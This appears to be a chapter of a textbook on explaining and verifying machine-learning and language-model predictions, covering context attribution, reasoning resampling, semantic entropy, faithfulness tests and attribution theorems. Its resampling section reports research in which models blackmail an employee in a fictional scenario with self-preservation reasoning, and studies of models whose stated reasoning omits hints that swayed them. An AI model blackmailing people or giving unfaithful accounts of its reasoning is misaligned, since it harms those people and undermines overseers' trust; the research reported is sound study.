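Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. The AI that helped some of them was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between people who had no help, people who saw a recommendation and people who explored the evidence without one. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before saying a theme was present. Those who only explored the evidence were about as cautious as people without help, but took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

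Benk and Miller called the lower threshold a hidden bias. Whether it is harmful depends on the task. The participants without help were already reluctant to say that a theme was present, so a lower threshold would have made them miss fewer real themes but raise more false alarms. The same change would be more worrying in a criminal investigation, where a false alarm could mean accusing an innocent person.

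Both experiments that found no gain in accuracy used yes/no questions, where evidence against one answer is evidence for the other. Only Le and colleagues used three labels. Miller's approach may therefore be more useful when several labels are plausible, but three experiments with different tasks are too few to be sure.

### When the true label is missing

Comparing labels can identify the right one only if it is among the candidates. Nguyen and colleagues found that the bird classifier's top label was correct for 85.9% of photographs, and its top five included the true species for 97.5%. For the 14.1% where the top label was wrong, which is when people most need an alternative, the true species was missing from the top five about 18% of the time. Adding more labels would reduce this problem but give people more to read.

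Longer lists don't help if the true label is not one of the model's labels, as with a photograph of a bird from outside the 200 species. A conformal set can't contain the true label in such cases, and its guarantee doesn't apply if the calibration set had none of them. People can still reject every candidate if none of the neighbours looks right, as long as the display has that option.

Sometimes the evidence for a wrong label looks very good. The loan model has no label for fraudulent applications. An applicant with forged pay slips and a false payment history may closely resemble past repayers and look nothing like past defaulters, so comparing the two labels would make "repay" seem even better supported.

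## How is a single answer from a language model checked?

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, which can replace a label's score. The model also has to generate any alternative answers, because there is no fixed list of labels to choose from.

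Suppose the lender uses a language model to answer questions about application files. To judge how secure the applicant's job is, the loan officer asks when the employer opened, and the model answers "1998". To check this answer, she could remove parts of the file and see whether the answer becomes less likely, look for similar text in the model's training data, or ask the question several times and compare the answers.

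### Removing parts of the context

The context is the text a model receives with a question, such as the documents in the file. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) measures how much an answer depends on each sentence of the context. It works like LIME but doesn't give more weight to variants close to the original. The method removes about half the sentences at random, calculates how probable the original answer still is, and repeats this, for example 32 times. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, using a technique that sets most weights to zero.

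The sum predicts the log-odds of the original answer instead of its probability p:

log [ p / (1 − p) ] ≈ b + Σ wᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is kept and 0 if it is removed, b is a constant, and wᵢ is the sentence's attribution. Suppose the probability of "1998" is 0.9 with the full file and 0.5 with one sentence of the employer's letter removed. The log-odds fall from about 2.2 to 0, so that sentence's attribution is about 2.2, provided that its effect doesn't depend on which other sentences are removed.

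Setting most weights to zero works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example with a context of 98 sentences, 32 random removals were enough, whereas removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98 runs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method with two models on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 removals, it matched or outperformed every alternative they tried, including removing one sentence at a time.

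The method finds sentences that caused an answer, whether or not they support it. If the highest-scoring sentence in the file is about the employer moving offices in 1998, the officer has found where the answer came from and why it is wrong. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted malicious instructions in the context, and the method ranked them as the most influential text more than 95% of the time.

Running the model again for each removal takes a lot of computation. *Tokengeist* (2026) reports that ContextCite needs 64 runs per attribution, while methods that use attention weights, the numbers inside the model that control how much it draws on each earlier token, need only one. Simple averages of these weights don't reliably show what influenced an answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) therefore uses removals on a set of training examples to learn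 which attention weights predict the effects of removal. For new answers, the method needs only the weights. It was about as accurate as methods that use many removals for each answer, and several times more efficient.

### When removal misses what an answer depends on

A sentence can get a low score even though the answer depends on the fact it contains. One cause is repetition, which also made the occlusion results misleading in the film review example. Here, the employer's letter and a credit report might both give 1998.

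*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on six-page extracts that contained the same fact more than once. The researchers first covered only the passage that a benchmark listed as the source, and then every copy they had found. Depending on the model, 76% to 94% of correct answers stayed correct with the listed passage covered, but only 20% to 53% did with every copy covered. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most recent model, had the highest percentage in both tests. For 41% to 56% of the correct answers, covering only the listed passage would have wrongly suggested that the answer didn't depend on the fact. When the researchers ran ContextCite on one of the models, it split the credit among the copies, so the listed passage got about a third of its usual score.

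Yuan and colleagues chose these extracts because they contained copies of the fact, but such copies are common in practice. They found copies for about a fifth of the questions in one benchmark of long documents, and for 14 of 26 questions about financial reports. Removing every copy shows whether the answer depends on the fact, but not which copy the model used.

The model may also know the fact from its training. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) point out that a low score can mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model didn't need it. They compared how four methods ranked the same passages before and after training a model on the relevant knowledge. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores couldn't reliably distinguish knowledge in the context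 from knowledge the model already had.

Replacing a fact is a better test of this than removing it. The officer could change 1998 to 1971 throughout the file and ask again. If the answer becomes 1971, the model used the file, and if it stays 1998, the model probably relied on memory. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) ran this test on factual questions. Each model received five passages and cited its sources. The share of answers that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model to 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B.

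The four larger models in that test attached citations to 89% or more of the answers they gave from memory, about the same rate as for their other answers. With an unaltered file, such a citation looks correct because the passage agrees with the answer. Abbas and colleagues found that a standard program for checking whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at detecting these cases. ContextCite, which they tried on one model, also did no better than chance.

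The rates depend on how wrong the new value is. For one model, the share rose from 4.6% when dates moved by two to five years to 16.3% when they moved by more than a century. A model may therefore process the passage but not use its date because the date is implausible, and the test would count that as memory. In about a quarter of cases, answers from the largest model (14 billion parameters) included both dates and an objection to the source. All the models were small by current standards, so the rates for leading models could be quite different.

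### Resampling the steps of written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. One can test whether a sentence in it affected the answer by rerunning the model many times from just before that sentence and comparing the final answers.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, generated 100 continuations that kept a given sentence and 100 that started just before it. From the second group, they used only those in which the model wrote something with a different meaning in its place. They then measured the difference between the two sets of answers:

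importance = Σ p(a) · log [ p(a) / q(a) ]

Here p(a) is the share of continuations without the sentence that end in answer a, and q(a) is the same share for continuations with the sentence. Suppose 90% of continuations with the sentence reach the right answer and 10% reach a particular wrong one, while those without it split evenly between the two answers. The sentence's importance is then 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. If the sentence made no difference, its importance would be 0.

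In one example, a model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. A base-16 digit usually takes four binary digits, so the model at first reasoned toward 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 becomes 110, without a leading zero. The share of continuations that reached 19 fell between the 6th and 12th sentences, then rose sharply at the 13th, where the model started converting the number to decimal. An older method, which stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, did not show that the 13th sentence was important, because the model had not yet done the calculation.

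Bogdan and colleagues studied 20 chains of thought from ten maths problems. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered earlier work mattered more on average than those that recalled facts or did calculations. A calculation may be essential to the answer and still get a low importance score, because once the model has chosen a plan, it will do the calculation anyway. The main study covered only one model. The method also needs a lot of computation, because an average chain of 144 sentences requires more than 14,000 continuations.

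People can't easily tell from the text which steps matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step changed the probability of reaching the same final answer, using 50 continuations per step. In one chain, two steps raised the possibility of a mistake. The first left the probability unchanged, but the second increased it from about 52% to 94%. For a small model, only about 2% of steps made a clear difference. When the researchers asked other language models to pick out these steps from the text, even the best achieved only a ninth of the maximum score the data allowed.

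The older method is still useful for finding when an answer first becomes available. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) used it on three models and found that the final answer often became available from one sentence to the next. This often happened after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in one model and after 43% to 68% in another. The models often rechecked their work afterwards, but this hardly affected the answer. With one model, altering a fifth of the numbers after this point left the answer unchanged in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when the altered numbers came before it.

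Scalena and colleagues included only problems where reasoning clearly helped. The 95% figure may also partly reflect how models handle finished text. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that a model given a complete chain of thought tends to copy the answer stated there instead of following the steps. Damaging other parts of the chain may then have little effect, even if the model needed those steps when it first wrote them.

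### Matching an answer to training text

A language model's training examples are documents, so the closest equivalent of a nearest-neighbour search is to look for training documents that resemble the answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds exact matches in the public training data of the OLMo models, which amounts to 4.6 trillion tokens for the largest of them.

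1. Find the longest sequences of words in the answer that also appear in the training data.
2. Keep the most distinctive ones, which are usually long or contain rare words.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each sequence.
4. Rank the documents by how closely their words match the question and answer.

A search takes about 4.5 seconds because the system uses an index of every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. The system can therefore look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. If the officer finds "opened in 1998" in a training document, she can often follow a link to the original web page and judge whether it is reliable.

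Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the answer, or even as evidence for it. A match is a sequence of words, which may not amount to a claim. In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), one match for a biography of Celine Dion is "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began". A longer match could come from a page that quotes a claim to deny it.

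Even the closest match may have had little influence if many others are like it, as with past loan applicants. The model may also have learned the date from a page that words it differently, which an exact search would miss. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found this problem with computer code, where renaming the variables broke long matches into short fragments that many documents shared, so the true source no longer ranked first.

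Showing that a document caused an answer would require retraining the model or using one of the influence methods described earlier. Liu and colleagues considered influence functions impractical for trillions of tokens.

Searching by meaning instead of exact wording is still a poor way to find the training examples that influenced an answer. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) tests how well embeddings predict the effect of training on different groups of examples. Predictions from ordinary text embeddings had an average rank correlation of only about 0.08 with the actual effects. Training the embeddings to predict influence raised this to 0.20, and a better way of combining the examples in a group raised it to 0.26.

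Some tests of influence methods blur the same distinction. *TRAK* (2023) describes a benchmark meant to test whether methods find the training examples that caused a model to state a fact. The benchmark scores methods on whether they find examples that express the fact, which is easier to check, but these may not be the examples that caused the model to state it.

### Asking the same question several times

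Repeated sampling can show which other answers the model might have given. This works only if the software chooses each token partly at random, because if it always chose the most probable token, the answer would be the same every time.

Counting different wordings would exaggerate the disagreement, because "1998" and "It opened in 1998" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy therefore measures how widely the answers vary in meaning. As *HalluScan* (2026) describes it, a second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The entropy is then

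H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose the officer asks ten times and gets 1998 seven times, 1989 twice and 2001 once. The entropy is

H = −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. Ten identical answers would give 0, and ten different ones would give log 10, or 2.30. An even split between two answers gives 0.69, which is less than 0.80 even though neither answer has a majority, so the groups are worth checking as well as the total.

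The groups also allow an alternative-label check. The officer can search the file for evidence of 1989 and might find that a parent company opened that year. She would have had no reason to look if she had seen only one answer.

A long answer may contain many claims, some more certain than others. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a version that tests one claim at a time. It generates 25 responses, sorts them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and calculates the entropy of their distribution across the three groups.

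Low entropy doesn't show that an answer is correct. If the model learned a wrong date from a popular website, it may give that date all ten times, and the entropy will be 0. The calculation uses only the model's own answers, so it can't detect an error that they all share. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, the model was wrong in nearly half of the cases where all its answers had the same meaning. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy as a way to detect confabulations, a subset of false statements. The model makes these errors more or less arbitrarily, so they tend to change from one attempt to the next.

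### Testing the model's own explanation

A user can also ask a language model why it gave an answer. Suppose it advises a loan officer to reject an applicant and gives late payments as the reason. This explanation is also generated text, so it could be plausible without being faithful. The officer can test it by changing the payment record to a clean one. If the advice stays the same, late payments weren't necessary for it. She can also change something the explanation left out, such as the applicant's name. If that changes the advice, the explanation was incomplete.

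Researchers often test whether a model's explanation is faithful by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint affected the answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

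In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) investigated how a hint can change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. They took 40 questions for which a hint made a wrong answer more likely and, for each, chose a chain of thought that never mentioned the hint. They copied the first part of the chain into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times. The more of the chain they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, so a reader often had no single bad step to catch. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices. For example, the word "Wait", which often comes before a model reconsiders, was 30% less common with hints.

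A model can mention a hint in its reasoning even when the rest of that reasoning has little effect on its answer. Du and colleagues gave a small model 100 personal stories whose writers, by wide agreement, had behaved badly. The model judged that the writer was not in the wrong 95% of the time when a hint suggested this verdict, compared with 37% without the hint. At least one reasoning step clearly affected the answer in 58% of responses without the hint, but in only 15% with it. The hint had apparently determined most answers before the reasoning began, so the steps made little difference even when they mentioned it.

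Resampling can also test the reasons a model gives. Macar and colleagues used a fictional scenario in which models sometimes blackmail an employee, and their reasoning may include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Models often repeat an idea after it is removed, so the researchers kept resampling until it stopped coming back. Across four models, statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision. Removing sentences that contained plans for the blackmail had a larger effect.

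This suggests that the statements about survival didn't drive the decision, but it doesn't rule out self-preservation as a motive. A model could have a tendency to protect itself that affects its plans whether or not it writes about survival.

The effect of an edit also depends on who or what wrote it. When Macar and colleagues inserted sentences they had written to discourage blackmail, the models' decisions changed little. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had larger effects, and some types eliminated the blackmail. An edit may therefore have no effect only because it doesn't fit the surrounding text.

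### Attribution graphs

The methods above mostly ignore the model's internal workings. An attribution graph instead traces one output through the model's internal features, which are patterns of activity that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts, such as "Texas" or "capital city". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic built these graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku in four steps in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

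1. Train a replacement for part of the model that does approximately the same calculations using features people can interpret.
2. Run the prompt and record which features are active.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and remove the weakest connections.
4. Test the graph by suppressing or changing features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

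For example, the model answered "Austin" when completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the answer became "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step, even though it never wrote the word "Texas".

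Graphs can also show when a model's explanation of its answer doesn't match how it computed that answer. When the model added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the total while another computed the last digit. But when asked how it got 95, the model gave the method taught in schools of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1.

The fourth step is essential because the replacement only approximates the model. The graph shows whatever the replacement misses as unexplained error, and it doesn't show why the model attended to particular words. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, so a graph of a new answer will probably give a less complete account.

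## Does the explanation reflect what the model computed?

The researchers who built attribution graphs checked them by changing features inside the model. Most explanation methods include no such check, and looking at an explanation is a poor substitute. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) discusses heatmaps for an image that a model labelled "bird". If the heatmap highlights the background, a viewer can't tell whether the model relied on the background or the heatmap is wrong. A faulty method could also produce a heatmap that highlights the bird when the model relied on the background.

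Nobody knows the true reasons for most of a large model's predictions, so researchers usually test faithfulness indirectly. They predict what should happen if the explanation is faithful, then check whether it does.

### Randomising the model

A neural network's weights contain what it has learned. If replacing them with random numbers leaves the explanation unchanged, the explanation can't have depended on what the network learned.

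In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this test to heatmaps for image classifiers. They randomised the weights layer by layer, starting nearest the output, and compared each new heatmap with the original. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of those labels. Such a network has learned nothing about which label is correct for an image, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

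The simplest method tested, the gradient, measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the score. It passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its heatmaps did not change no matter how many layers were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. A viewer could easily mistake the outline of a bird for an explanation of the label "bird".

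Integrated gradients adds up the gradient along a path from a baseline image to the real one. The shape of a bird remained visible in its heatmaps after several groups of layers had been randomized. But the signs of the attributions, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the label, stopped matching the original almost immediately, and someone who looked only at which areas stood out would have missed this change.

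*Sanity Checks* may have judged guided backpropagation too harshly. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the test depends on the task. When images contained more than one object but only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed.

Passing this test is weak evidence that an explanation is right. A method that scrambled the gradient would also give different results for different weights, but its output would explain nothing. The test can still expose a bad method, so researchers use it as a minimum requirement. For example, *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers and measures how much the heatmaps change.

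### Deletion and retraining

A deletion test removes features in order of their attributions, largest first, and records the score after each removal. If the attributions are faithful, the score should fall quickly.

For the loan applicant, the Shapley values rank the steady job first, the clean payment record second and low debt third. Removing them in that order takes the score from 0.80 to 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10, an average of 0.17. The reverse order gives 0.70, 0.30 and 0.10, an average of 0.37. The Shapley order has the lower average, so it does better on this test, as it should.

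Dembinsky and colleagues found 75 publications that proposed tests of this general kind. The tests share a weakness with the explanations they evaluate, because both need a replacement for whatever part is removed. The tests can also be circular. For example, occlusion has an advantage on a test that removes features and measures the drop, because occlusion works the same way. Dembinsky and colleagues raise a similar concern about counterfactuals, because the search for one often optimises the same quantity that researchers later use to evaluate it.

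Redundant features are a problem for this test, as they are for occlusion. In the earlier film review, an explanation that highlighted only "superb" would wrongly score badly.

Retraining avoids the problem of strange inputs by training a new model on incomplete ones. Researchers remove the features with the highest attributions from all the data before training, then measure how much accuracy falls. But this tests a different model, which may rely on other features. If the lender removed steady jobs from its records, a new model might use regular salaries instead and lose almost no accuracy, even though the original model relied on steady jobs.

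### Planting the right answer

Researchers can also design tests where they know the right explanation in advance, as with the loan model. Dembinsky and colleagues found 12 publications that test explanations on models people can read directly, and 119 that use datasets with a known answer, which was the largest group in their review.

In many of those datasets, the "known answer" is only what people think should matter, such as a hand-drawn outline of the bird. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that this tends to measure plausibility instead of faithfulness. If a model relies on the background, a heatmap that correctly shows this will get a low score. A method that always highlights the centre of the picture may do well, because photographers tend to put the subject there. Planting a shortcut in the training data gives a more dependable answer, as in the experiments described in a later section.

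For language models, *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) edits facts stored in a model so that the reason for its answer is known in advance. One copy might be edited to treat Berlin as the capital of France, and another to treat London as the capital. When asked whether Paris is the capital, both should answer no, but for different reasons. An explanation that mentions Berlin is then faithful only to the first copy, and a good test of faithfulness should score it higher for that copy.

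Measures of faithfulness are sometimes unreliable themselves. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) examined three measures for explanations that use recognisable concepts instead of individual pixels. It applied them to a perfect explanation of an image classifier and to two versions with random elements. Only the paper's own measure gave lower scores as the explanations became more random. A high score on either of the other two may therefore be weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

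### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta and colleagues proposed two measures that work for many kinds of explanation and don't require changing the input or the model:

consistency = P( x′ gets the same label as x, given that x′ gets the same explanation )

sufficiency = P( x′ gets the same label as x, given that the explanation of x is also true of x′ )

Here x is the case and x′ is another case drawn at random from the population of interest. Suppose a model labels a landscape "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Consistency is how often other pictures with that explanation are also labelled "savannah". Sufficiency is how often pictures that contain a zebra get that label, including those with a different explanation.

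Consistency and sufficiency can differ widely, as the loan model shows. A method could explain every approval with "has a steady job" and every rejection with some missing feature. Everyone given the explanation "has a steady job" would have been approved, so its consistency would be 1. But if all eight possible applicants are equally common, the model rejects half of those with steady jobs, so the sufficiency would be only 0.5. The explanation leaves out the payment record, which lowers its sufficiency but not its consistency.

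Dasgupta and colleagues estimated both measures for four methods that highlight words in film reviews. The classifier was a weighted sum of words, so one method could take the most important word directly from the model.

| Words highlighted | Consistency | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Word with the largest weight in the model | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Words chosen by Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| First word of the review | 0.37 | 0.48 |
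| Every word of the review | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last row is misleading. Highlighting every word should score 1 on both measures, since two identical reviews always get the same label. But no two reviews in the sample were identical, so there was nothing to compare, and the estimate defaulted to 0. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that no estimation method can solve this problem when every explanation is unique.

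SHAP has a similar problem. In theory its consistency is perfect, because the attributions and the baseline add up to the score, so two people with the same attributions must have the same score. In practice, hardly any two people have exactly the same attributions. On census income data, Dasgupta and colleagues estimated SHAP's consistency at 0.02, and the estimate rose to 0.95 when they rounded the values coarsely.

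The results also depend on who is in the population. When the census data was split into two groups with different proportions of high earners, Anchors had the highest consistency in one group and SHAP in the other. A lender that tested its explanations on last year's applicants would need to test them again if its applicants changed.

### What the variety of tests implies

In their review, Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the tests from 362 publications into 41 groups. Eighteen measure faithfulness directly, while others cover properties such as brevity, stability and speed. Few tests have a threshold for a good result, and researchers do not agree on which tests to use.

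The claim "our explanations are faithful" is therefore incomplete unless it names the test. With so many tests available, a developer could also report only those on which its method does well. The review did not compare the tests experimentally, but *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares some of them on tabular data. As its title suggests, the tests can disagree, so choosing a test raises the same problem as choosing an explanation.

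Dembinsky and colleagues recommend using several complementary tests and comparing the results with those for random explanations. The comparison is useful because a score of 0.6 is much more impressive if random explanations score 0.2 than if they score 0.55. An explanation that passes every test may still not improve people's decisions, as the next section discusses.

### When methods disagree

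In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. The interviewees counted it as disagreement if the methods named different top features, ranked them differently or gave the same feature opposite signs, but not if only the numbers differed, since methods use different scales. One had seen two explanations of the same rejected loan, where a bankruptcy counted towards the rejection in one and against it in the other.

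Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets. The amount of disagreement varied enormously:

- **News articles:** for most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words were the same word in the same position.
- **Images divided into regions:** LIME and Kernel SHAP put about 85% of the top regions in the same position.
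- **Images as individual pixels:** the rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001.

On tabular data, explanations disagreed at least as much for a neural network as for a simpler model. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations stabilized, so random sampling was probably not the main cause of the disagreement.

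Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct, because they measure different things. Occlusion and Shapley values, for example, gave the loan applicant's steady job different attributions. The problem is that people often don't know what a given method measures.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for a model that predicted a defendant's risk score, choosing pairs that disagreed. Participants chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time when it was one of the two, and the gradient multiplied by the input only 7%. Their reasons mostly had little to do with the model being explained. About a third of the reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. A further 32% were that one explanation fitted the participant's intuition better, a criterion that favours plausible explanations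 whether or not they are faithful.

The paper reports that 86% of respondents used personal rules of thumb or didn't know how to resolve disagreements in their own work. This figure comes from only 14 people, of whom seven used rules of thumb, five had no clear approach, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. Users then face fewer conflicting explanations, but agreement doesn't show that the methods are right, because they could all miss the same thing.

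*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose steady jobs and regular salaries nearly always occur together. Two equally accurate models may then rely on different features. A ranking that is faithful to each model must change between them, so it isn't stable. The lender can avoid the conflict by calling the two features tied, but then the ranking is incomplete. It can still rank them faithfully for one fixed model, but the ranking may change when the model is retrained.

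### Two models with the same explanation

Suppose the lender considers a second loan model:

s = 0.10 + 0.40J + 0.20P + 0.10D

It has no product term, so each feature always adds the same amount. The applicant would see no difference between the models in either the score or the Shapley values:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's score | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Shapley value of steady job | 0.40 | 0.40 |
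| Shapley value of no late payments | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Shapley value of low debt | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Score without the clean payment record | 0.40 (default) | 0.60 (repay) |

Late payments would have changed the label under the first model but not under the second. The officer can't tell this from the score and the Shapley values, because they are the same for both models. The Shapley values are correct in both cases, but they divide up the score rather than predict what happens when one feature changes.

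Occlusion does distinguish the models, since it gives the clean payment record a score of 0.40 in the first and 0.20 in the second. Occlusion and Shapley values give the same scores for the second model. Their disagreement about the first model shows that its features interact.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a much more general result about methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of one term per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own term. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

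Suppose a model uses only income. Any complete method must give income an attribution equal to the applicant's score minus the average score in the background set. If these are 0.60 and 0.50, the attribution is 0.10. This doesn't show how the score would change if the applicant earned slightly more or less. A small pay rise could raise the score in one model and lower it in another, even though income gets 0.10 in both. The proof constructs such pairs by making two models behave differently near the applicant and then adjusting them elsewhere until their attributions match.

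The theorem concerns anyone who uses an attribution to decide between two descriptions of the model's behaviour near a case, such as "the score rises with income" and "the score falls with income". It states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the chance of recognising the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of recognising the first. A coin toss gives 0.5 for each, which also adds up to 1. Both are measured on the least favourable model, so the theorem rules out a guarantee of beating chance, but it doesn't show that attributions mislead people about every model.

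The proof depends on two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around the case, and the baseline must include values outside the range in question. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would also work for features with more than a few separate values, but yes/no features are too simple, so the two loan models only illustrate the idea. Second, the model must come from a class flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way elsewhere. Neural networks generally meet this condition, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

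Real models may be less awkward than those in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They used each explanation method to judge whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was especially sensitive to that feature, then checked the answers by changing one feature at a time and running the model. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did well on images.

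The image results may be too pessimistic, because the questions concerned single pixels and people usually look at whole regions of a heatmap. But people do use attributions to answer such questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The theorem shows that this doesn't follow in general. Someone can also deliberately build a model for which common explanation methods give misleading results.

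### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues' own answer is to define the question precisely and then run the model on enough changed inputs to settle it. To find out whether a model responds to a feature, one can try n random values of that feature within a distance δ of the original. If the model does respond, the chance of detecting this is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest change in output that matters and L is a limit on how steeply the output can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, each try has a 40% chance of success, so five tries give a 92% chance. There are no false alarms, since a model that ignores the feature never responds.

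The number of tries grows quickly with the number of features that may act together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that, with the same settings, a detection rate above 90% for a ten-pixel watermark takes about 20,000 runs. That may be practical for a small classifier, but it would take a lot of computation for a large language model. The method also needs a value for L, which users may not know.

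The loan officer's question is much easier to answer. She can change the payment record to "late payments", run the model once and read the new label. Attributions can help her choose which features to test first, as long as she doesn't skip a feature because its attribution is low.

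## Do explanations lead people to accept right predictions and reject wrong ones?

Even when an explanation passes every test of faithfulness, the loan officer must still decide whether to accept the label. Researchers study such decisions by showing people a series of predictions, some right and some wrong, and recording which ones they accept. The overall accuracy of these decisions can be misleading, because if most predictions are right, anything that makes people accept more of them will raise accuracy, even if people get no better at spotting errors.

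A better measure is the agreement gap:

gap = share of right predictions accepted − share of wrong predictions accepted

If the officer accepts 90% of right predictions and 70% of wrong ones, her gap is 20 percentage points. The gap is 0 for someone who accepts everything and 100 for someone who never makes a mistake. In the bird experiment described earlier, showing one neighbour from each of five labels, instead of five neighbours that all had the predicted label, raised the gap from 13 to 29 points.

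People sometimes make the same mistake as a model on their own, so accepting a wrong prediction isn't always over-reliance. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Physicians who weren't shown the wrong suggestion still gave that diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40%), and the difference was not statistically significant. Comparing the results for two displays is therefore safer than interpreting the result for one.

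### Highlights and neighbours for heartbeats

*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, which introduced the heartbeat system described earlier, also tested it on 11 physicians and three medical students. They used three displays:

- **LIME:** the predicted label, its probability, and highlights on the parts of the signal that LIME ranked as most important.
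- **Neighbours:** the 50 nearest training examples with their labels.
- **Neighbours and editor:** the same neighbours, plus a tool for stretching, compressing, amplifying or dampening parts of the signal and running the model again.

Each person judged 12 heartbeats with each display. The model was right about eight of them and wrong about four.

| Display | Agreed with right predictions | Agreed with wrong predictions | Gap (points) |
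|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 64% | 73% | −9 |
| Neighbours | 70% | 48% | 22 |
| Neighbours and editor | 67% | 50% | 17 |

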